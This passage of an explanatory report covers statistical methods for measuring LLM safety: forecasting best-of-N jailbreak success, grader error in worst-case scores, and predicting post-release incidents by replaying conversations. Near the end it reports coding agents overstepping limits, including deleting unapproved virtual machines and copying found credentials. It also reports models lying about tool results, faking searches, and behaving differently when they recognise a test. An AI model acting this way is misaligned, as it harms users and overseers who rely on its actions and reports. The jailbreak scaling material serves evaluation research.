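Small elicitation probabilities can also add up over many prompts, as they do over repeated tries at one prompt. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, using the test results and the extended line to simulate all the later prompts. With 1,000 test questions, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

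These forecasts all assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and the researchers didn't test what happens when they don't. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks this assumption. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a few lucky or unlucky prompts can change its slope. A tester could apply the method to a single neighborhood by drawing variants at random, but it would then forecast only the worst of n random variants, which may be far milder than what a directed search would find.

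### How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker can also make many attempts at the same request, and testing 1,000 attempts for each of several hundred requests requires several hundred thousand attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that predicts the result of such a test from fewer attempts.

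As before, a request survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The share of requests still unbroken, U(N), is the average of this quantity over all requests, so it depends on how p varies among them. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, whose density is

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The parameters α and β set the shape, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α means that many requests are nearly unbreakable. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution gives

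U(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The integral is easy because multiplying by (1 − p)ᴺ only adds N to the exponent β − 1. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β). Therefore

U(N) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, adding 1 to the argument of Γ multiplies its value by about N, so adding α multiplies it by about N^α. This leaves

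U(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have broken, and most of those left have a p of around 1/N or less. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p that low is roughly proportional to N^(−α), which explains the power law.

With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves 40% of the unbroken requests unbroken. With α = 1, it leaves only 10%. A larger α thus means that risk grows faster with the attacker's budget. (The paper states the reverse in one passage, contradicting its own formula.)

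To make a forecast, the tester makes n attempts on every request and finds the α and β that best explain the number of successes on each. The observed unbroken share then gives

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 10.7% should be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the law on 159 requests from HarmBench. They combined three attackers, two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders into 12 setups. One attacker randomly changes letters and capitalization, ADV-LLM adds strings written by a trained model, and Jailbreak-R1 rewrites the request. The researchers made 10,000 attempts on each request in every setup, so they knew the true success rates. The table shows forecasts from 100 attempts for some of the setups, all with HarmBench's own grader. The baseline assumes that each request's observed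 success rate is its true p.

| Attack and target | True share broken after 1,000 attempts | Baseline | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across all 12 setups, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. Nine of the 12 Beta forecasts were too low, and the largest error was about six points.

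The fitted α also helps explain why the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM succeeds more often than random changes on a single attempt, but random changes succeed on more requests within 15 attempts. The fitted α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random changes.

The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that random changes would break 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. In their simulations with a fixed total number of attempts, testing many requests about ten times each worked better than testing a few requests hundreds of times.

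The fit was statistically acceptable in nine of the 12 setups. The other three had too many requests that broke almost always or almost never. The forecasts for those three were still close, but in five of the 12 setups more than 98% of requests had broken after 1,000 attempts, so a forecast for those five could not have been much too high.

As a harder test, suppose half of the requests in a set break on 50% of attempts and the other half on one attempt in 10,000. Fitting the Beta distribution to the results expected from 100 attempts per request gives an α of about 0.155.

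| Attempts per request | True share broken | Baseline | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 50.5% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 81.6% | 50.5% | 76% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 50.5% | 83% |

The Beta forecast is 10 points too high at 1,000 attempts, where even the baseline is more accurate, and 17 points too low at 100,000. The fitted distribution includes many requests with success probabilities of 0.1% or 1%, which would break between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The example has no such requests, so its true curve stays almost flat and then rises steeply.

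The researchers describe an extension for requests that can never break. If these make up a share π of the set, the share of requests broken levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase, instead of approaching 100%. But 100 attempts can hardly tell an unbreakable request from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts, since the second will also almost always show no successes. In the example, the data fit a final success rate of 50% about as well as one of 100%. This uncertainty matters most for well-defended models, where every attempt fails on many requests. Feng and colleagues left the leading models of the time out of their tests because of the cost.

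### Finding the prompts a model passes half the time

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue that testers should look for a model's boundary, the prompts it passes about half the time. They object to fixed benchmarks because scores near 0% or 100% hide differences between models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a Claude Opus model scored 91.3% and a Qwen Plus model 90.4%, but they differed by over 20% on a harder version. They also object to worst-case attacks because an attack tailored to one model yields prompts that are hard to compare with those found for another.

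Prompts near the boundary are informative because their results are the least predictable. One answer provides p(1 − p) of information about a model's position, where p is the chance that the model passes. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at p = 99%, so a tester needs about 25 times as many answers to get the same precision from prompts that the model passes 99% of the time.

To compare models, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation places them and the prompts on a single scale, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

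P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model passes a prompt half the time if its ability equals the prompt's difficulty. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one point higher, and 95% of the time if its ability is three points higher.

The evaluation covers four kinds of behavior: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that sound risky, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with false claims. For each, the researchers generated 500 prompts by adding up to three complications, such as a role-playing frame, to a basic request. Nine open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, each answered every prompt 40 times. The researchers kept a prompt if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, and calculated its difficulty from the results.

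A new model then answers the prompts that are most informative about its ability. If it lies outside the range of the nine reference models, an automated search combines requests and complications to find new prompts, with the reward

1 − 2 |observed pass rate − 0.5|

A jailbreak search would instead favor prompts that the model always fails. The nine reference models also answer the new prompts, which puts those prompts on the existing scale.

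Wang and colleagues tried this on five models from other families. The table shows the models' estimated abilities before the search added any prompts. Zero is the average ability of the reference models.

| | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.30 | −0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus | 1.78 | −1.18 |
| Phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
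| Falcon-H1R 7B | 3.60 | −2.20 |

Falcon-H1R is the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones. On prompts of zero difficulty, its estimated abilities imply that it refuses 97% of the harmful requests but answers only 10% of the harmless ones.

The scale is fairly stable. When the researchers removed any one of the nine reference models and recalculated the difficulties, that model's estimated ability changed by at most 0.08. Estimates outside the reference range are less certain. For harmful requests, the reference models' abilities range from −0.76 to 1.05, while Falcon-H1R's was estimated at 4.91 from the short adaptive test, 3.60 from all the original prompts, and 3.28 after the search had added prompts near its boundary. The leading commercial models could be even further above the reference range. A reference model of average ability passes a prompt of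 difficulty 3.3 only about 3.5% of the time, or once or twice in 40 answers, so its answers give little information about exactly how hard the prompt is.

The shared scale also depends on models finding roughly the same prompts difficult, but Cao and colleagues found that models rarely do worst on the same wording of a prompt.

A high estimated ability doesn't rule out isolated failures. Suppose a model's ability is five points above the difficulty of every prompt in a neighborhood. Under the Rasch model, it should fail on each prompt about 0.7% of the time. If it actually fails every time on one odd wording out of 1,000, its estimated ability will hardly change, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it repeatedly.

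## How do grading errors distort a worst-case score?

One unsafe answer fails a seed prompt, so one grading mistake can fail it too. A false alarm is a safe answer that the grader marks as unsafe, and a missed failure is an unsafe answer that it marks as safe. A few such mistakes barely change an average over thousands of answers, but they can greatly change a worst-case score.

### How false alarms add up

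Suppose a model never gives an unsafe answer, and the grader wrongly flags a share f of its safe answers, each independently of the others. With n variants per seed, the earlier formula for independent tries gives the share of seeds that appear to fail:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and 100 variants, 63% of perfectly safe seeds appear to fail. This lowers the model's worst-case score from 100% to 37%, but its neighborhood average only from 100% to 99%. The table shows the share of safe seeds that appear to fail at other error rates.

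| False alarms per safe answer | 10 variants | 25 variants | 100 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| 2.3% | 20.8% | 44.1% | 90.2% |
| 7.6% | 54.6% | 86.1% | Over 99.9% |

The last two error rates come from a real grader. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methodology paper for FAR.AI's ranking, compared its grader with human labels on 600 answers to jailbreak attempts. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that people labeled safe, and 7.6% of the safe answers about chemical threats.

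To keep false failures below 5% of safe seeds with 100 variants each, a grader can wrongly flag only about one safe answer in 2,000. Confirming this accuracy with 95% confidence would require testing the grader on about 5,800 human-labeled safe answers and getting no false alarms.

In a jailbreak test, n is the attacker budget, so grading mistakes matter more at high budgets. If the grader's false alarm rate is between 0.1% and 0.5%, a perfect model could score anywhere from 90% down to 61% with 100 attempts. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that results vary more at high budgets. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, it again called high budgets particularly challenging, but mentioned only the model's robustness. OpenAI didn't give an error rate for the grader in either card's description of the test.

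### Missed failures

Missed failures make the worst-case score too high. Let q be the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches. If j of a seed's n variants get an unsafe answer, the seed appears to fail with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ (1 − q)ʲ

In the earlier example, Model A fails on all 25 wordings of four of every 100 seeds, and Model B fails on one wording of every seed. The table shows their expected scores from a grader with f = 1% and q = 80%.

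| | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, neighborhood average | 96% | 95.8% |
| Model B, neighborhood average | 96% | 95.8% |
| Model A, worst case | 96% | 75% |
| Model B, worst case | 0% | 16% |

Model A's worst-case score drops 21 points because the grader reports at least one false failure for 22% of its safe seeds. Model B's rises 16 points because the grader sometimes misses a seed's only failure. The average scores are almost right because false failures and missed failures nearly cancel out.

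*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows how far real graders can differ. The researchers collected four million answers from a small Qwen model, using 10,000 variants of each harmful request, and labeled 500 by hand. They estimate that 14% of the answers the Granite grader flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's grader. But of the harmful answers that at least one of the two flagged, Granite flagged 85% and HarmBench's grader 30%.

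The researchers also found harm in 3 of 96 answers that both graders had passed. The graders passed about 3.8 million answers, so if that sample is typical, they missed about 120,000 harmful ones, four times as many as they caught. Because the sample included only three harmful answers, the true number could be anywhere from 25,000 to 340,000.

### When errors cluster

These formulas assume independent errors, but graders tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answers. When false alarms cluster on certain seeds, fewer safe seeds appear to fail. If the grader wrongly flags 10% of answers on a tenth of the seeds and none elsewhere, its average error rate is still 1%, but with 100 variants per seed only about 10% of safe seeds appear to fail, compared with 63% if the errors were independent.

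Missed failures distort a worst-case score more when they cluster. If a seed has five unsafe answers and the grader has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it almost never misses all five, but a grader that doesn't recognize that kind of harm will miss them all.

False alarms can also account for nearly all the apparent failures on the prompts where a model is safest. On the 20 prompts that were hardest to break in the Qwen test, Granite alone flagged 2,893 of 200,000 answers, or 1.4%. Of the 97 flagged answers that the researchers could label with confidence, only two were harmful. A steady rate of false alarms also undermines forecasts of attack success, because even a request that never draws a harmful answer will appear to draw one after enough attempts.

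*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders against human labels on answers from jailbreak attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only answers that another grader had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals, so the four would do better on a full set of answers. In one comparison, an attack that tries thousands of random variants had the highest measured success rate, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful.

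That correction lowers the score too much when a request has several flagged answers, since only one has to be harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this. Two people labeled 400 flagged answers and found that 59% were harmful when the attack drew one answer per request. In runs with many answers but only one flag, 54% of the flagged answers were harmful. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 answers per request, the paper's correction lowered the success rate only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

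Several flags together are weaker evidence of a real failure on hard prompts. If 14% of flags are real, as for Granite overall, ten independent flags have a 78% chance of including at least one real failure. If only 2% are real, as on the 20 hardest prompts, the chance falls to 18%.

### Reviewing 312 apparent failures

A model can also seem to fail on a variant that no longer asks for anything harmful. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in a test of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The test used 97 requests about self-harm, violence and bias from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. Opus 4.8 refused 94 of them in their original form, and GPT-5.5 refused 93.

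The LEST method changes requests in seven ways. It can replace words with synonyms, add or delete an adjective or adverb, switch between first and third person, paraphrase the request, or swap one identity group for another. Some variants went through several changes in a row. Automatic checks removed variants that were ungrammatical or too different in meaning from the original request, which left 1,836.

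Both models answered every variant, and three automated graders voted on whether each answer was a refusal. The graders found 312 cases in which a model refused the seed but complied with a variant, 126 for Opus 4.8 and 186 for GPT-5.5. Three researchers then checked whether each of these variants had kept its harmful intent. They also checked whether the model had really complied, except when they agreed that the variant had lost its harmful intent or couldn't reach a majority on that question.

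| Result of human review | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Variant had lost its harmful intent | 159 | 51% |
| Model had not really complied | 94 | 30% |
| Unclear or no majority | 40 | 13% |
| Confirmed failure | 19 | 6% |

Of the 293 cases that the researchers didn't confirm, 159 (54%) were variants whose intent had changed and 32% were grading errors. The share of grading errors could be higher, because the researchers didn't check the answers to those 159 variants.

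A search for failures tends to pick out faulty variants, because models are more likely to answer a request that has become harmless. The automatic checks on variants had seemed to work well in a separate sample of 150, where 89% had kept their harmful intent. Among the 312 variants that appeared to cause failures, only 28% had clearly kept it.

The graders' false alarm rate wasn't unusually high either. The 94 known false alarms are under 3% of the 3,417 answers to variants of refused seeds. But real failures were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them five to one. The proportion also varied widely by topic:

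| Topic | Apparent failures | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 209 | 5 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 60 | 1 |
| Violence and other harmful content | 43 | 13 |

Opus 4.8 had refused 84 seeds that had variants, and GPT-5.5 had refused 83. The 19 confirmed failures came from 6 of Opus 4.8's seeds and 5 of GPT-5.5's, so the worst-case scores on these seeds are at most 93% and 94%. They could be lower, because nobody reviewed the 3,105 answers that the graders hadn't flagged. If 1% of those were missed failures, they would add 31 to the 19 confirmed.

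Moshood and colleagues also compared the failures with 56 safety claims in the two models' system cards. They judged that complying with a harmful request would count as evidence against 11 of the claims, and SORRY-Bench had relevant requests for nine of these. The confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine.

This evidence is thinner than the count of six claims suggests, because one failure can contradict several claims. Four of the six are about Opus 4.8 and mental health, where there was only one confirmed failure. The evidence against a fifth, that Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", is also a single failure. The seed asked for the most offensive slurs to use against Black people, and the variant asked what slurs will be used against Asian Americans. The model listed slurs in all five runs, presenting them as potentially useful for education or content moderation.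 But the card's claim was about a specific test of bias in question answering, so it is debatable whether the list contradicts it.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the wording of the grader's instructions. Six models answered 400 HarmBench requests once each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Some versions told the grader to assess each claim in an answer separately, and others told it to judge the answer as a whole. Half also gave it the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination.

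| Model that answered | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate varied by 24 percentage points overall, and by up to 20 points between wordings of the same combination. In one pair of wordings, its unsafe rate was 13.3% when the instructions called the grader an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when they called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". The two wordings also had other small differences. Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer than GLM-5 under some wordings and less safe under others.

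Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their unsafe rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. A test about weapons or cybercrime would therefore be less sensitive to the grader's instructions.

Even a small shift in grading can change a worst-case score much more than an average. If new grading instructions raise the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%, a perfectly safe model's average drops by only 1.5 points, but with 25 variants per seed, the share of seeds that appear to fail rises from 12% to 40%. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which instructions were most accurate.

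### What the remedies cost

Human review of flagged answers removes most false alarms. Reviewers can stop at the first confirmed failure for each seed. For LEST, they read only about 9% of the answers, but the review took three people and left 40 cases unresolved. Finding missed failures takes much more work, because reviewers have to read many safe answers to find each unsafe one.

Running a prompt again takes little effort but mainly guards against chance variation in the model's answers. Moshood and colleagues sent each of the 312 variants four more times, and the graders again labeled 80% of the answers as compliant, although people had confirmed only 6% of the original cases. Regrading the same text may not help much either, since verdicts on identical text rarely changed in Larsen's tests.

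*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. With 100 variants and a 1% false alarm rate, requiring three flags reduces the share of safe seeds that appear to fail from 63% to 8%. But a seed with only one bad variant, like each of Model B's, will then usually pass.

Requiring a second grader to agree can also reduce false alarms, but it misses more failures. When Granite and HarmBench's grader both flagged an answer in the Qwen test, it was harmful 88% of the time. But of the harmful answers that at least one of them caught, only about 15% were flagged by both.

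Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of k graders is ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine graders worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The ten graders in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5, and using different model families or instruction styles didn't eliminate the shared errors. Neither result comes from a jailbreak test, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which graders nearly always agreed with each other and were consistently wrong.

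Finally, a tester can measure the grader's error rates on answers labeled by people and correct the score. If the grader flags a share p of all answers, the true failure rate is

(p − f) / (q − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as graders. In the example of Models A and B, the grader flags 4.16% of answers, and the formula gives the correct rate of 4%. But this estimate can't be used to tell the two models apart, because their averages are the same.

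Correcting the worst-case score directly requires very precise estimates of the grader's error rates. Suppose 63.4% of seeds appear to fail, each seed has 100 variants, and the grader never misses a failing seed. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, none of the seeds really fail, but if it wrongly flags 0.8%, about 18% do. Measuring a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 safe answers labeled by people. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the grader on more answers can't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small human-labeled sample.

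*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a tester can reuse a grader's measured error rates for new models only if those rates stay the same from model to model. FAR.AI's grader wrongly flagged 4.6% of safe answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but less than 3% from every other model. The method PPI++ doesn't assume constant error rates, but it generally needs new human labels for each model.

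Reviewing the flagged answers usually takes less work than correcting the score. A test with 100 seeds and 100 variants of each produces 10,000 answers, so a 1% false alarm rate adds only about 100 flags for people to check.

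## What do these scores predict about incidents after release?

Average scores on realistic conversations can predict fairly well how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, at least for common kinds of misbehavior. There is much less evidence on whether worst-case scores predict which models attackers will break or which will contribute to serious harm.

### Three quantities to predict

A developer releasing a model may want to know three things:

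- how often ordinary use will go wrong
- whether a determined attacker will succeed at least once
- whether a severe failure will ever happen

In ordinary use, the expected rate of unsafe answers is the average of s(x), the chance that a single answer to prompt x is unsafe, over the prompts people actually send. If that rate is 20 in 100,000 and users send 50 million prompts a day, the developer can expect about 10,000 unsafe answers a day. An average score predicts this number only if the test prompts resemble real ones.

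Attackers choose prompts that are likely to work, so an average over ordinary prompts predicts attackers' success poorly. A worst-case score for a stated attacker budget, such as OpenAI's worst-case defender success rate, predicts it better.

A severe failure can come from either group. Suppose each of N ordinary conversations has a chance u of causing severe harm, and each of M attackers has a chance v of doing so. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one severe failure is

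1 − (1 − u)ᴺ (1 − v)ᴹ

If u is one in 10 billion, a billion ordinary conversations have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one severe failure. Adding 100 attackers who each have a 2% chance of causing one raises the total to 88% if they succeed or fail independently. But attackers copy each other's methods. If all 100 depend on the same jailbreak, they will succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 11%.

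Neither kind of score is enough to calculate the chance of an incident after release. An attacker who gets an unsafe answer still has to do harm with it, and no test of the model alone measures how often that happens. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues help predict rare failures in ordinary use, but they don't cover attackers who adapt.

### The case for averages and the case for worst cases

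In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue for scores averaged across realistic conversations. They object that many tests use "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", chosen because it is likely to cause failures. A developer can't work out from a 5% failure rate on such prompts how many users will see a failure. Models can also often recognize an artificial test, and may behave differently as a result.

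Refusal rates have a related problem, according to Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They treat all kinds of harmful requests as equally common. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply two numbers:

estimated failure frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real prompts in the category

The table applies this formula to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The shares come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

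| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real prompts | Failures per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(For the last two rows, the paper gives about 1,150 and 120, which don't follow from its formula.) The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but its estimated number of failures is almost six times as high for sexual content because people ask for it much more often. These figures are rough because real prompts in a category may be milder than the benchmark's.

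The argument for worst-case scores starts with attackers, who don't send a random sample of ordinary prompts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to be "motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures", as SecurityWeek reported. Once one of them finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. A failure can also be severe enough that even one is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents its realistic averages as a complement to red teaming, which the company still considers necessary for rare, severe failures.

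### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people had with an earlier model:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehavior, and have a language model grade them for known kinds.
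4. Use the share of answers showing each kind of misbehavior as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

Williams and colleagues studied four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The sample left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and anyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

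The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the simulations retrospectively.

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5 times, where error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

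Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To turn a failure rate on hard prompts into a forecast for real use, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content:

log(real rate) = a × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + b

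Each line had only three points, one for each earlier model. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers. Hard-prompt tests exist for only nine of the 20 behaviors.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | Simulation forecast | Hard-prompt forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
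| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with other crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | | 35.2 |

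Simulation was closer than hard prompts for six of the nine kinds of content. The exceptions were harassment, self-harm and graphic violence, though the differences for the last two were small.

The researchers also checked whether each method predicted the direction of change. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and hard prompts in 7 (54%). But the two methods differed in only five cases, three of which concerned extremism. No model had failed the hard-prompt test for extremism, so that test couldn't predict any change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and hard prompts nine.

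The statistical evidence for simulation is also weaker than one might expect from the 92% figure. In the forecasts registered before release, its advantage over hard prompts could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The advantage was clear in the updated forecasts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found an error that had made the hard-prompt forecasts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the result was borderline (p = 0.047). They don't call it confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

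Simulation also did no better than assuming that rates would not change (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The overall comparison gives more weight to common behaviors, so one bad forecast, for fabricated facts, was enough to make simulation do worse.

The largest error was a forecast 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of some behaviors still differed greatly from the real ones. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences between the simulated and real setups, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulated setup had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a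 factor of about 2.5.

The same grader labeled answers before and after release, so the study shows that simulation can predict that grader's verdicts. If the grader overlooks some kind of harm, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be too low and may still agree.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated replays as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the nearly 100% for material from conventional tests.

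Outside researchers can't get OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Simulation is much less useful for predicting attacks. The old conversations include some jailbreak attempts, but those users were reacting to the old model's answers. Simulation also can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

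The results also don't show how well worst-case scores would have predicted incidents, because the hard-prompt tests use a fixed set of unusually difficult prompts.

### Forecasting the behavior of coding agents

OpenAI used simulation again before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI predicted that ChatGPT users would see about as much unsafe content as with GPT-5.5, except that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much.

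OpenAI also simulated the work of coding agents used by its own staff. This is harder than replaying a chat, because an agent's next step depends on files and online services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Another language model therefore simulates the tools, using a copy of the code and a record of how the tools responded in the past. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell real from simulated runs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

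A monitor rated the agents' misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol took more level-3 actions than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. In another case, it searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to get a job running. OpenAI saw no level-4 actions, which would be part of a broader plan against the user's interests.

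The agreement between simulation and monitoring is encouraging, but it only partly tests forecasting, because some of the replayed work came from staff using a nearly final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation therefore already contained situations that the new model had helped create. OpenAI also warns that its staff use agents differently from its customers, and it describes the absolute rates as low. The result concerns the average rate of level-3 actions.

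### Does one kind of robustness predict another?

A worst-case score would be more useful for forecasting if models that resist one kind of change also resisted others. Research on image classifiers gives reasons to doubt that they do. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks on artificial changes, such as added noise and adversarial attacks, and on natural ones, such as new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set.

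A network that does well on the original pictures usually does well on new ones too, so the researchers had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard network's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the original ones, and defined

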